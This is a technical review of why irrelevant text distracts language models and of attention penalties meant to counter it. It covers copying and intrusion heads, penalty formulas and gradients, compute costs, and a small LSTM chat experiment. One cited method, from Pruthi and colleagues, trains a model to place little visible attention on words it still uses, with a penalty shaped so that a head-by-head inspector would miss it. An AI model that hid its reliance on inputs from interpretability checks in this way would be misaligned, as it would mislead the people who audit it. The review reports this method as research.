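Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, give the example "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence is true and contains nothing about China, but it can raise the probability of "Tokyo" as the next word. Induction heads do a related kind of copying that relies on a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text, they lead the model to predict B when A appears again. Goyal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *ENTRAP-VL*, point out that entrainment requires only that a token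 appeared earlier, not that a pattern repeats.

Niu and colleagues switched off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and identified 36 of its 1,024 heads as responsible for copying in questions about capitals. They concluded that different kinds of question mostly involve different heads. Zheng and Shi tested that conclusion on 19 kinds of relation, such as country and capital or part and whole. They measured the margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus the distracting answer's. They kept the 1,722 of 2,280 test prompts in which the model initially preferred the correct answer and the distractor reduced the margin by at least 0.5. The average reduction in these prompts was 3.86.

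Switching off 80 heads, chosen by a search over all the relations together, raised the margin by nearly one and a half times the amount lost. Choosing 80 heads for the specific relation worked about as well. Heads chosen for one relation worked best on that relation, and somewhat better on related ones than on unrelated ones. Copying therefore seems to depend on a shared group of heads, plus some that matter only for particular relations. Switching off the top 20 heads from the shared search restored only 21% of the lost margin, and switching off the top 40 restored 72%, so the shared group is fairly large.

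Switching off heads and measuring the result gives stronger evidence than a correlation. But a recovery above 100% means the model preferred the correct answer more strongly than it had without any distractor, so the intervention did more than undo the distraction. Every distractor in this test also repeated the wording of the question, so some of the copying could come from induction, and the test can't separate that from other causes.

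Kukreja and colleagues removed the repeated cue but kept the copied word in place, and the copying heads still promoted that word at 7–26% of their earlier strength. They also replaced the value at the distractor's position with the value of another word, keeping all attention weights fixed. The heads' output shifted toward the new word, so what a head copies depends on the value.

Copying explains why a distracting word's score rises, but not every wrong answer. It could account for the $960 in the soap problem, but not for the $96. When Kukreja and colleagues stopped eight copying heads per model from attending to an irrelevant prefix, the correct word's logit changed only slightly, by between −0.01 and +0.11. When the prefix contained the answer, the same block lowered that logit in four of five models, by up to 0.13, because these heads also copy useful words.

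### Losing support for the correct answer

A word's probability can fall because another word's logit rises. But the logit of "Berlin" itself falls when "Computers are useful" comes before "The capital of Germany is". Nothing in the inserted sentence suggests a different capital, so this drop needs a separate explanation.

After an irrelevant prefix, the model still retrieves what it learned about Germany, but less of that information reaches the final position, where the model predicts the next word. Kukreja and colleagues measured how strongly the feed-forward layers added related information at the position of "Germany" and found that the prefix caused almost no change.

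They then looked for the attention heads involved, which they call intrusion heads. For each head they measured two quantities over many questions:

- the attention mass that the head places on the irrelevant prefix from the final position;
- the drop in the head's direct contribution to the correct word's logit when the prefix is added, counted as zero if the contribution rises.

A head's intrusion score is the attention it places on the prefix multiplied by the drop in its contribution, averaged over questions. If a head places 0.3 of its attention on the prefix and its contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.3, it scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 on that question. A high score requires both attention to the prefix and a drop in contribution, but it doesn't show that one caused the other.

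The researchers examined twenty high-scoring attention heads in each of five models, after excluding heads that retrieve useful information from the context. A short irrelevant prefix raised these heads' attention to the prefix by 0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B and by up to 0.25 in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. In Llama, almost all of this attention was diverted from the special token that marks the start of the input, which often receives attention that has no other use. The words naming the relation, such as "capital", lost only 0.01, so the prefix took little attention from the question.

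Splitting each attention head's output by source shows that the part from the prefix promoted the distractor's words but had almost no direct effect on the correct word. The correct word lost support because the part from the question promoted it less strongly when the prefix was present. In Llama, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the largest drop was in the contribution from the question's last token. In GPT-2 XL, it was in the contribution from the words naming the relation and the subject.

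To test whether these changes matter, Kukreja and colleagues ran each question without the prefix, saved the outputs of the twenty highest-scoring heads at the final position, and substituted them into the run with the prefix. The table shows the percentage of the prefix's effect on the correct word's logit that this reversed. In the last column, the prefix contains the answer, so a positive number means a loss of useful support.

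| Model | Short irrelevant prefix | Long irrelevant prefix | Helpful prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2 | 22.5 | 15.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.9 | 22.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −12.0 | 73.6 | 41.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 57.8 | 31.7 | 15.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 93.0 | 32.1 | 14.0 |

Twenty random heads never reversed more than 4.7% of the effect of an irrelevant prefix, so the selected heads clearly matter. But in Llama and Mistral they account for less than a quarter of the loss. The short prefix had raised Qwen's logit for the correct word, so its score of −12.0 is not a failed recovery.

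In a broader version of the test, the researchers replaced the outputs of all attention heads in the middle third of the layers. This restored 41–90% of the lost logit in four models but did not work for Qwen. Across all five models, it also removed 33–87% of the benefit of a helpful prefix. The researchers then left those outputs alone and instead blocked the same heads from attending to the prefix from the final position. That raised the correct word's logit by at most 0.17, compared with a loss of 1.5 to 1.9 in Llama. Most of the harm in these layers therefore doesn't come from the final position attending directly to the distractor. Its effect may instead reach that position through the question's tokens, which come after the prefix and can attend to it.

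The amount of attention the prefix receives also poorly predicts how much it harms the answer. In another test, the researchers replaced the prefix's keys and values in the intrusion heads with those of neutral text of the same length. The correct word became more probable in Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 XL, although the heads' attention mass on the prefix changed by no more than 0.005.

Kukreja and colleagues also tried a mask that needs no second run without the distractor, so it can work in ordinary use. It blocks attention from the final position to the added text in about ten intrusion heads. On four tasks, including GSM-IC and questions about medical abstracts, it recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy. This average is uncertain because the result for the medical questions is 63% in the paper's main table but 45% in its appendix. A mask on the twenty highest-scoring heads, some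 of which also retrieve useful information, recovered only 31%.

The paper also reports that replacing the entire vector at the final position with the one from a clean run gave 97.6% recovery. In Llama, this happened at layer 30 of 32, where the clean vector already contains nearly everything the model needs for its undistracted answer. The high recovery therefore does little to show where the distraction arises.

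None of Llama's twenty highest-scoring intrusion heads is among the 36 copying heads that Niu and colleagues found. The two groups are clearly different, but the lack of overlap is unremarkable because two random groups of these sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average. Seventeen of the twenty intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with three of the 36 copying heads.

The effect of restoring the heads' outputs is evidence that the heads play a causal role, at least in small models that complete short factual sentences. It is less clear why the question's contribution weakens. A head may give the question's tokens less attention, or earlier layers may have changed the vectors at those tokens' positions. Llama's attention to the relation words barely changed, which favours the second explanation for that model.

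### What training rewards

These accounts describe trained models but don't explain why training would leave them vulnerable to irrelevant text. A common argument is that in most training documents, earlier sentences help predict later ones, and a word that has appeared once is likely to appear again. Training a model to predict the next token therefore rewards it for using all the preceding text, and the model rarely sees a passage it should ignore.

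Training rewards a model for predicting that words will repeat. Suppose a rare name makes up one in 10,000 words of ordinary text, but one in 100 words of any document that has already mentioned it. A model that raises the name's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 after the first mention lowers its average loss by about 0.036 per word in such documents. The same tendency would raise the probability of "Tokyo" after an irrelevant sentence about Japan.

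The argument is plausible, but none of the studies above tests it. Kukreja and colleagues say their measurements don't address the behaviour's origins in training. Mohsin and colleagues claim that training of this kind favours completing patterns over drawing inferences. This is related, but a model could be poor at inference and still ignore irrelevant text, or the reverse. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on data with different amounts of irrelevant text and compare how easily irrelevant text distracts them.

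There are also reasons to doubt this argument. Developers often pack several unrelated documents into one training sequence. Unless they block attention between the documents, the model gets practice at disregarding earlier text, though usually with a special token to mark the boundary. The argument also doesn't explain why false statements raise the probability of their own words more than true ones do. Results from later training are mixed. In *Lost in the Noise*, reinforcement learning on examples with distractors improved accuracy, while supervised fine-tuning mostly reduced it.

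### What a penalty on attention could change

An attention penalty acts most directly on competition. Lowering the distractors' scores raises Δ, and in the example with 1,000 distractors, an increase from 5 to 7.3 would bring the evidence's weight back up from 0.13 to 0.60. The penalty helps only if the evidence receives the attention that the distractors lose. In Llama's intrusion heads, most of the attention that the distractor gained had been on the start token, and a penalty could return it there. The penalty also could not resolve Liu's contradictions, because nothing in the input shows which of two codes for the river is correct.

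A penalty could also limit copying, because a head copies less of a word when it attends to it less. The effect would depend on which heads the penalty covers. If it averages attention over all 1,024 heads in Llama, the 80 heads in Zheng and Shi's shared set make up only 8% of the average, and training could lower the penalty mostly by changing the other heads. The copying heads must also keep copying from useful text, so training would have to make them distinguish it from irrelevant text rather than attend less to everything.

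The lost support for the correct answer is harder to address with an attention penalty. A penalty on attention from the final position would act on the direct route from the distractor to the intrusion heads, which the ten-head mask blocks with some success. It would miss any change the distractor has already made to the question's tokens, unless it also penalized attention from those positions. Choosing the heads in advance also carries a risk, because training can change which ones matter. Only six of the ten heads selected for the mask in Llama-3.1-8B were also selected in its instruction-tuned version.

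If the training data causes the distraction, the attention penalty may be unnecessary, because distractor augmentation already gives the model examples in which ignoring part of the input lowers the loss.

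## How an attention penalty is built

Training with an attention penalty uses the same examples as distractor augmentation. The developer also has to choose a formula for the penalty, decide which attention weights go into it, and find a way to read those weights without using too much compute or memory.

### The training procedure

Xing and Gulla (2022), in *Evaluating and Improving Context Attention Distribution on Multi-Turn Response Generation*, trained chat models to pay less attention to messages that had strayed in from other conversations. Their method, put in general terms, processes each training example as follows:

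1. Draw a distractor from another example in the training data.
2. With a set insertion probability, insert it at a random place before the question or final message. Otherwise leave the example as it is.
3. Record the distractor mask m, which is 1 for each inserted token and 0 for every other token.
4. Run the model and compute the task loss against the original target answer.
5. Read the attention weights from the chosen heads, layers and positions.
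6. Compute the penalty from these weights and the mask.
7. Add the penalty, multiplied by λ, to the task loss, and update the model's parameters to reduce the sum.

If step 2 inserts nothing, the mask contains only zeros, the penalty is zero, and the model trains on the task alone.

The mask is used only to calculate the loss and is never part of the model's input, so the model doesn't need one after training.

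### Squared and logarithmic penalties

Let aᵢ be the attention weight on token i, n the number of tokens, and p = Σᵢ mᵢaᵢ the attention mass on the distractors. Xing and Gulla penalise the mean squared attention weight on masked tokens:

R = (1/n) Σᵢ (mᵢaᵢ)²

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, use a logarithm instead. With λ included, their penalty is:

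λR = −λ·log(1 − p)

The log penalty is the negative logarithm of 1 − p, which is the chance of avoiding the distractors if one token is picked at random with the attention weights as probabilities. The main loss of a language model has the same form, with the probability of the correct next token in place of 1 − p. With λ at 1, the log penalty is 0 when the distractors receive no attention, 0.34 when they receive 0.29, as in the four-token example, and 2.3 when they receive 0.9. With the same λ, the squared penalty is only 0.02 in the four-token example and never exceeds 1/n.

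Pruthi and colleagues designed their penalty to show that a model can place little attention on certain words, such as "she" or "Ms.", while still using them to predict a person's occupation. The formula does not depend on whether the masked tokens are useful, so it also applies to distractors.

The simplest penalty, λp, is the one that Mohsin and colleagues propose, though they report no experiment with it.

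### How each penalty changes the attention scores

Training changes attention weights by changing the scores behind them. A positive gradient on a score means that the loss rises with the score, so training lowers it, and a negative gradient means that training raises it. Because the softmax makes all the weights sum to 1, a loss that involves only one weight still has a gradient on every score. If gⱼ is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight aⱼ, then

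∂L/∂sⱼ = aⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ), where ḡ = Σᵢ aᵢgᵢ

is the gradient on the score sⱼ. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) gives the same rule in matrix form. A token's score goes down if its weight adds more to the loss than the attention-weighted average ḡ, and up if it adds less.

For the log penalty, the calculation takes three steps:

1. The penalty changes with a distractor token's weight at the rate g = λ/(1 − p). For any other token, g = 0.
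2. The distractors hold a share p of the attention, so the average is ḡ = λp/(1 − p).
3. Substituting both into the rule gives a gradient of λaⱼ on a distractor's score and −λaⱼ·p/(1 − p) on any other token's score.

For the squared penalty, g is 2λaⱼ/n for a distractor token and 0 for every other token. When the distractor is a single token with weight a, the gradient on its score is (2λ/n)·a²(1 − a).

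The table applies these formulas to the four-token example with λ = 1. The last column gives the gradient of the task loss, assuming the evidence has a value of 1, the other tokens have a value of 0, and the task loss falls by as much as the head's output rises.

| Token | Attention weight | Log penalty | Squared penalty | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.47 | −0.19 | −0.020 | −0.25 |
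| Question word | 0.17 | −0.07 | −0.007 | +0.08 |
| Filler | 0.06 | −0.03 | −0.003 | +0.03 |
| Distractor | 0.29 | +0.29 | +0.029 | +0.14 |

Both penalties lower the distractor's score and raise every other token's score in proportion to the attention it already receives. The evidence's score rises more than the filler's only because the evidence started with more attention. The penalties therefore don't teach the model which of the remaining tokens are relevant. The model has to learn that from the task loss, which raises the evidence's score and lowers the filler's.

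This matters because the distractor took most of its attention from the start token in Llama's intrusion heads. *Surgery* (2026) calls such tokens attention sinks and says they are ubiquitous in language models of all sizes. Suppose the four-token example also had a start token, with a score of 4. The start token would take 78% of the attention and leave the evidence with 11%. The log penalty would then direct 83% of its upward push to the start token and 11% to the evidence. The evidence would have little to regain, because it had lost less than one percentage point to the distractor.

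These gradients are derived as if training could change each score separately. But a head computes all its scores with the same query and key matrices, so an update that lowers one token's score also changes the scores of similar tokens. If a distractor closely resembles the evidence, lowering its score may lower the evidence's score too, unless the task loss corrects for it.

### Why the squared penalty fades

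In the four-token example, where the distractor's weight is 0.29, the log penalty's gradient on the distractor's score is about ten times the squared penalty's. The ratio grows as training lowers the weight. At a weight of 0.05, the gradient is 0.05 for the log penalty and about 0.001 for the squared penalty, a ratio of about 42. This happens because the log penalty's gradient is proportional to the weight, while the squared penalty's is roughly proportional to the square of the weight when the weight is small. Raising λ doesn't remove the difference. A λ of 10 would make the squared penalty about as strong as the log penalty at a weight of 0.29, but less than a quarter as strong at 0.05.

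The squared penalty also weakens as inputs grow longer, because it averages over all n tokens. In an input of 1,000 tokens, a single distractor token with a weight of 0.29 has a gradient of 0.0001. Real distractors usually contain many tokens, which weakens the penalty further. If 20 distractor tokens share the 0.29 equally, the sum of their squared weights is one twentieth of what it would be for a single token. The squared penalty is then about 0.000004, while the log penalty is still 0.34 because it depends only on the total weight on distractor tokens. Summing the squares instead of averaging them would remove the effect of input length, but spreading attention over more distractor tokens would still weaken the penalty.

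When distractor tokens have very unequal weights, the squared penalty can raise the weaker one's score. With weights of 0.5 and 0.05, the stronger token accounts for most of the attention-weighted average ḡ, and the weaker one adds less to the loss than that average. Training therefore raises the weaker token's score, as it does for tokens outside the mask. The log penalty lowers the scores of both.

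Input length was less of a problem for Xing and Gulla than it would be for a language model. Four of their five model designs assign one attention weight to each message instead of each token, and most conversations in their data had only four to eight messages before the reply. Applying the same formula to thousands of tokens would require a much larger λ, and the right value would depend on each input's length.

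The squared penalty puts little pressure on small weights, which may be useful because a model may need some attention to a passage in order to recognise that it is irrelevant. The log penalty continues to reduce the attention until it is almost gone, but it is also effective when a head attends almost exclusively to the distractor. With a single distractor token at 0.95 and λ = 1, its gradient is 0.95, whereas that of Mohsin and colleagues' penalty, λa(1 − a), is just under 0.05. The log penalty grows without limit as p approaches 1, but its gradient on a score never exceeds λ. The main numerical risk is that a computer rounds p up to exactly 1 and then has to take the logarithm of zero.

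### Averaging over heads or penalising the worst one

Both formulas describe a single set of attention weights, so a developer has to decide how to combine a transformer's many heads. Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways. One averages the log penalty over all of them:

λR = −(λ/H) Σₕ log(1 − pₕ)

Here H is the number of heads and pₕ is the distractor mass in head h. The other version penalizes only the head with the largest distractor mass. They added it because someone checking the model head by head might notice a single head that attends strongly to the masked words.

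Whether the penalty is the average or the maximum over heads makes a large difference when only a few heads attend to the distractor. Suppose one head places 0.9 of its attention there and the others none. The average penalty is 0.19 with 12 heads and 0.002 with the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, while the maximum penalty is 2.3 in both cases. Averaging over the heads of a large model could therefore leave the heads that attend most to the distractor almost unchanged unless λ is very high.

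Penalising the maximum, by contrast, gives a gradient to only one head for each example, so training has to work through the heads in turn, and the head it corrects may not affect the answer. A developer could instead average over a smaller group of heads already known to cause distraction, though training can change which heads cause it.

### Which layers and positions to include

A penalty also has to specify the querying positions, which are those whose attention to the distractor it counts. For BERT, Pruthi and colleagues counted only attention from a special token at the start of the input, because BERT's classifier uses that token's final vector. BERT's other tokens can attend in both directions, so they could have picked up information from the masked words and passed it to the special token. Pruthi and colleagues prevented this by separately blocking attention between masked and unmasked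 words in every layer.

Text-generating models have no such token. The nearest equivalent is the position from which the model predicts the next word, and a long answer has many such positions. Xing and Gulla computed their penalty at each step of generating the reply. In a transformer, that would still leave out attention from the question's tokens to the distractor, which can also affect the reply.

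*Back to the Question* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, supports including the middle layers in the penalty. It identifies attention between distracting images and text tokens in those layers as a key path by which the images corrupt answers, and blocking that attention reduced errors. Kukreja and colleagues' results suggest the same for text. A penalty restricted to the last layers might act after the distractor's content has reached the question.

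A reasonable default is to penalise attention to the distractor from the answer's tokens, and from the question's tokens if they come after the distractor. Penalising attention among the distractor's own tokens would discourage the model from reading the passage at all, because that attention is part of how it works out what the passage means, and would have no direct effect on the question or the answer. Tokens before the distractor need no penalty in most text-generating models because they can't attend to later text. Penalising all layers gives the broadest coverage, but attention in early layers may help the model recognise the distractor as irrelevant.

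### Penalty weight

λ determines how much accuracy on the task the training will sacrifice for a given fall in attention. Pruthi and colleagues compared values of 0, 0.1 and 1. After each pass through the training data, they saved a version of the model, and from these they chose the one with the lowest attention to the masked words among those whose accuracy was within 2% of the original. That rule suited their aim of changing attention without changing performance. Someone trying to reduce distraction should choose by accuracy instead, on inputs both with and without distractors, because low attention is only a means to that end.

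Xing and Gulla added the penalty directly to the task loss, which amounts to a λ of 1. The same λ can have very different effects in different designs, because the size of the penalty depends on the formula, the number of heads in the average and, for the squared version, the input length.

An auxiliary loss can interfere with the main loss when λ is too high. *Improving Large Language Models with Concept-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains extra output heads alongside the main one and discards them afterwards. Because the extra heads' losses were larger, training tended to improve them to the detriment of the main loss. The researchers multiplied the extra losses by 0.01 and reduced their influence further over the course of training. An attention penalty is a different kind of loss, so the value 0.01 doesn't carry over, but the same schedule might help. A penalty that starts strong and then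 fades would shift attention early and let the task loss determine the final behaviour, though attention to distractors might return once the penalty is weak.

### Insertion probability and variety

Xing and Gulla tried inserting a distractor with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 1. Always inserting one generally worked worse, which they attribute partly to the model learning to assume that every conversation contains a distractor. Leaving some examples unchanged also gives the model practice on ordinary inputs, where all the earlier text may matter.

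The number of distractors can also vary. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes training data in which a marked block specifies which instruction the model should carry out and on which data. For each original example, the researchers generated variants with one to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data from other examples. The target output was the same in every variant. This is distractor augmentation without an attention penalty, but a developer could add one by masking everything the marked block doesn't refer to.

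Varying the number and position of distractors makes it harder for the model to learn a shortcut, such as ignoring whatever comes second. If the distractors came from a short, fixed list, the model could memorise the list. Drawing them from other training examples prevents this, because a distractor in one example is useful text in the example it came from. Always ignoring certain words would then lower the penalty but worsen the model's answers where those words are useful, so the model has to use the sentence's relation to the question.

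### Where the labels come from

Insertion provides labels automatically, but the labels record only where a sentence came from, and a sentence from elsewhere can still be relevant. One of Xing and Gulla's examples is a technical support chat about moving disk drives, with two messages added from other conversations. One is "Yes.", which could fit into almost any conversation. The other is an instruction to update the system's software, which is plausible advice in many chats about Ubuntu, the operating system discussed in all these conversations. A mask that marks such messages as distractors may train the model to disregard text that could help it.

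The opposite error occurs when the original text already contains irrelevant material. Xing and Gulla point to messages such as "Haha sucker." in the middle of a technical discussion. Nobody inserted that message, so its mask value is zero. When an example also contains an inserted distractor, the penalty raises the score of "Haha sucker." along with the scores of the useful messages. The task loss may counteract this, but only if attending to the message makes the reply worse.

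A developer could mark naturally occurring distractors by hand or with another language model, but this would cost more and introduce new errors. A word list is cheaper. Pruthi and colleagues used one to mark gendered words, which are easy to list. A list is less suited to marking irrelevant passages, because whether a passage is irrelevant usually depends on the question. They also suggest penalising the few tokens that receive the most attention when the words to penalise are unknown. That might serve their purpose, but it would be a poor way to reduce distraction, because in a model that works well those tokens may well be the evidence for the answer.

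### The cost of reading attention weights

Reading the weights took few computing resources in the small chat models that Xing and Gulla trained, but in a large language model it can take more than any other part of the method. The basic implementation of attention stores a weight for every pair of tokens in every head, or about 67 million weights per head for an input of 8,192 tokens. At two bytes per weight, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would need roughly 137 gigabytes for a single training example, more than many graphics processors can hold.

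Most current software avoids this with fused kernels, which are programs that perform several steps of a calculation on the processor without writing the intermediate results to its main memory. The best-known one, introduced in *FlashAttention* (2022), computes exact attention block by block and never stores the full set of weights. Its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the input instead of the square of the length. In the original tests it needed up to nine times fewer memory accesses than standard attention, and *Chopper* (2025), a study of inefficiency in model training, cites a speed-up of 7.6 times for the attention calculation.

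An attention penalty needs the attention weights, but these kernels don't normally return them. In PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, the standard attention function returns only the attention output, according to the documentation for *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention*. An early version could also return the weights, but PyTorch's developers removed that option in *Update SDPA API and make function Public*, explaining that the function's main purpose was to give access to fused kernels.

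The simplest solution is to switch back to the basic implementation. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, the guide to a popular library of language models, explains how to do this with a single setting. Switching back gives up the savings in speed and memory, but this may be acceptable for short inputs. At 1,024 tokens, the attention weights in the Llama example take up about 2 gigabytes.

For longer inputs, a developer can calculate only the weights that the penalty uses. If the penalty counts attention from 50 positions in the question and answer, the program needs 50 rows of weights per head instead of 8,192. In the Llama example, this reduces the memory from 137 gigabytes to about 0.8. The fused kernel still computes the model's ordinary output, and a separate calculation multiplies the 50 queries by all the keys.

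The log penalty allows another shortcut because it depends only on p, the total attention on the distractors. The program calls the fused kernel a second time with the same queries and keys, but with the distractor mask in place of the values. The output is then Σᵢ aᵢmᵢ instead of Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, which gives p for every position without storing individual weights. This requires a second attention calculation in each penalised layer. The program also has to turn off dropout, which randomly sets some weights to zero during training, because it would make p inexact. The squared penalty can't use this method directly because it requires the square of each weight.

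The log penalty can also be computed from the log-sum-exp of the attention scores, which is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. When λ is 1, the penalty equals the log-sum-exp over all tokens minus the log-sum-exp over the tokens outside the mask. In the four-token example, that is 2.75 − 2.41, or 0.34. PyTorch's *torch.nn.attention.flex_attention* (2024) describes a fused function that can return the log-sum-exp, so a program could run it once normally and once with the distractors blocked. The function is still a prototype, and a developer would first have to confirm that gradients pass through the log-sum-exp output, because without them the penalty would have no effect on training.

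## An experiment that penalised attention to inserted dialogue

Xing and Gulla's 2022 experiment appears to be the most direct early test of penalising attention to inserted distractors. They trained small chat models with and without the penalty, then measured how much attention the models gave to messages from unrelated conversations. They compared the penalty with distractor augmentation in only one model design, where the penalty did slightly better at its best setting. The experiment provides no evidence that the models wrote better replies.

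### Data and model designs

The models learned to write the next message in Ubuntu technical support chats. The data contained about 480,000 conversations for training, 20,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The researchers chose these chats because they mix technical advice with casual talk, which makes irrelevant messages easier to tell apart from relevant ones.

All the models were encoder-decoder systems built from LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that reads text one word at a time and carries information forward in a vector that it updates at each step. Each model had four layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Xing and Gulla say that their method would also work on transformers, but most chat models that represented each message separately were LSTMs. They compared five designs:

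- Non-hierarchical: the decoder attends to every word of the conversation separately.
- Dynamic: each message has a single vector, taken from its last word, and the decoder attends to whole messages. The attention weights change with each word of the reply.
- Static: this uses the same message vectors, but the query is the vector of the last message, so the weights stay the same throughout the reply.
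- DynamicUI and StaticUI: a further LSTM reads the message vectors in order and passes its result to the decoder at the start of the reply. "UI" stands for utterance integration.

The researchers trained each design with insertion probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, which makes 20 variants. At 0, the model never sees a distractor. They also trained StaticUI at 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 without the penalty, bringing the total to 23.

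Each of the nine test sets inserts at most two messages before the last message of a conversation. Three sets use random messages from other conversations, with insertion probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. The other six use one of two fixed pairs of sentences. One pair consists of common words ("Why should I help you?" and "I have my right"), and the other contains words that are rare in the data ("Would you have lunch?" and "I should have lunch"). Each pair appears at the start, in the middle or at the end of the earlier messages.

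### The DAS ratio

Xing and Gulla measured the results with the distracting attention score ratio, or DAS ratio:

DAS ratio = average attention to inserted messages / average attention to original earlier messages

They calculated this ratio for each test conversation and took the mean. Neither average includes the last message, which the model has to answer. A ratio of 1 means that the model attends to distractors as much as to the rest of the earlier conversation, and a lower ratio is better.

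Suppose the earlier messages in a conversation include three original ones, with attention weights of 0.15, 0.12 and 0.09, and two inserted ones, with weights of 0.10 and 0.08. The last message receives the remaining 0.46. The three original ones average 0.12 and the two inserted ones average 0.09, so the DAS ratio is 0.09/0.12, or 0.75.

If half the attention on each earlier message shifts to the last message, the attention mass on the distractors falls from 0.18 to 0.09, but the ratio stays at 0.75. The researchers prefer the ratio because a model that simply relies more on the last message has not become better at telling the earlier ones apart.

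### What the penalty added to augmentation

The table shows three versions of StaticUI on test conversations that always contain random distractors. Two of the versions were trained with distractors, using an insertion probability of 0.7. The attention columns give the average attention per message as a percentage of an equal share, so a message at 100 receives as much attention as the average message in the conversation.

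| Training | Attention to inserted messages | Attention to original earlier messages | DAS ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 47.7 | 62.7 | 0.76 |
| Augmentation alone | 44.3 | 64.4 | 0.69 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 34.0 | 52.1 | 0.65 |

Even the model trained without distractors gave them only about three quarters as much attention as the original messages, so ordinary training had taught it to tell them apart to some extent. Augmentation lowered this ratio by 0.07, and the penalty lowered it by another 0.04, so the penalty accounted for about a third of the total improvement. The paper's headline figure is an improvement of about 10% for penalised models over models trained without distractors, so it includes the effect of augmentation.

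The penalty also reduced attention to the earlier original messages. In a conversation with two distractors, five earlier original messages and a last message, these averages imply that adding the penalty to augmentation would shift 2.6% of the total attention from the distractors and 7.7% from the five original messages to the last message. The penalty did not treat the last message specially, but the model already attended to it most. In the static designs, the last message also supplies the query, and the dot product of a vector with itself tends to be large.

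The same shift occurred in conversations without distractors, where average attention to earlier messages was 55.4% of an equal share with augmentation and 43.7% with the penalty. Xing and Gulla expected this, noting that the last message usually contains more of the relevant information but that some earlier messages are still important.

It is unclear how much of the shift the penalty caused. The three StaticUI models trained with augmentation alone also differed widely on conversations without distractors, giving earlier messages 71.1%, 55.4% and 76.5% of an equal share at insertion probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. These figures don't rise or fall steadily with the insertion probability, which suggests that training runs differed a lot by chance.

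### The effect of insertion probability

The next table gives the DAS ratio for every design when the test conversations always contain random distractors. All rows except the last are for models trained with the penalty, which has no effect at an insertion probability of 0.

| Design | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-hierarchical | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Static | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
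| StaticUI | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Dynamic | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| DynamicUI | 0.93 | 0.80 | – | 0.85 |
| StaticUI, augmentation alone | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The paper prints 0.93 for DynamicUI at 0.7. All nine figures for that model on the random test sets are identical to those for the non-hierarchical model trained without distractors, so they are probably a copying error.

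Training with distractors and the penalty lowered the ratio at 0.5 in every design and at 0.7 in the four designs with usable figures. The researchers recommend 0.7, but its advantage over 0.5 is small, and the Static model did slightly better at 0.5.

Always inserting distractors had much less consistent results. With the penalty, it raised StaticUI's ratio to 0.94, compared with 0.76 for the model trained without distractors, but it also made StaticUI worse at its main task. Its perplexity was 49.6, compared with 44.6 without distractors in training. A perplexity of 49.6 means that the model is on average as uncertain about each next word as if it were choosing among 49.6 equally likely words.

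Xing and Gulla's explanation is that the model comes to expect a distractor every time. That cannot be the complete explanation, because the version with augmentation alone also saw distractors in every training conversation, yet its ratio was 0.69 and its perplexity 44.1. The penalty doesn't always cause the problem either, since the Static model had the same penalty and the same constant insertion, and its ratio was 0.68 and its perplexity 44.0. One failed training run could explain StaticUI's result, but the paper gives only one result per variant, which is too few to tell.

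The penalty's advantage over augmentation also depends heavily on the insertion probability. At 0.7, the penalised StaticUI had the lower ratio on seven of the nine test sets. At 0.5, it was lower on three, higher on four and equal on two. At 1.0, it was lower on only one. Over all 27 comparisons, the penalty did better in 11 and worse in 14.

### Distractors just before the last message

LSTM models tend to attend more to recent messages, so the DAS ratio depends on where the distractor is. The table shows this for the two fixed sentence pairs and the same three versions of StaticUI as before. Where training included distractors, the insertion probability was 0.7.

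| Inserted pair | Position | No distractors in training | Augmentation alone | Augmentation and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | Start | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Common words | Middle | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Common words | End | 1.32 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Rare words | Start | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Rare words | Middle | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Rare words | End | 1.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With messages inserted in the middle, the position on which Xing and Gulla base most of their analysis, the penalty lowered the ratio by 0.03 to 0.04 more than augmentation did. Augmentation did slightly better when the insertion came just before the last message. The model without distractor training was most vulnerable there, since it attended more to the inserted messages than to the original ones.

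The penalty reduced attention to distractors in that position. Attention to the common-word pair fell from 60.2% of an equal share with augmentation alone to 51.7% with the penalty. The ratio didn't improve because attention to the original messages fell more, from 61.2% to 50.6%.

Comparing the distractors with the original message directly before them reduces the effect of position. Without distractor training, the common-word pair received about 1.1 times as much attention as that message. With augmentation, it received just over 0.9 times as much, and adding the penalty barely changed this ratio.

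### How much the results can show

Only StaticUI has a version trained with augmentation alone. The other four designs also had lower ratios after training with distractors and the penalty, but without that comparison, the penalty's share of the improvement is unknown. If augmentation accounted for two thirds of it, as in StaticUI, the penalty's effect would be small.

The choice of StaticUI probably also favours the penalty. The researchers ran the extra comparison on this design because it had the best overall results, and its ratio of 0.65 is the lowest of any penalised model on that test. The best of many results is usually partly due to luck, and the augmentation models did not go through the same selection. The ratios of those three models, which had no penalty, ranged from 0.69 to 0.72, so a difference of 0.04 is only slightly larger than the variation among them.

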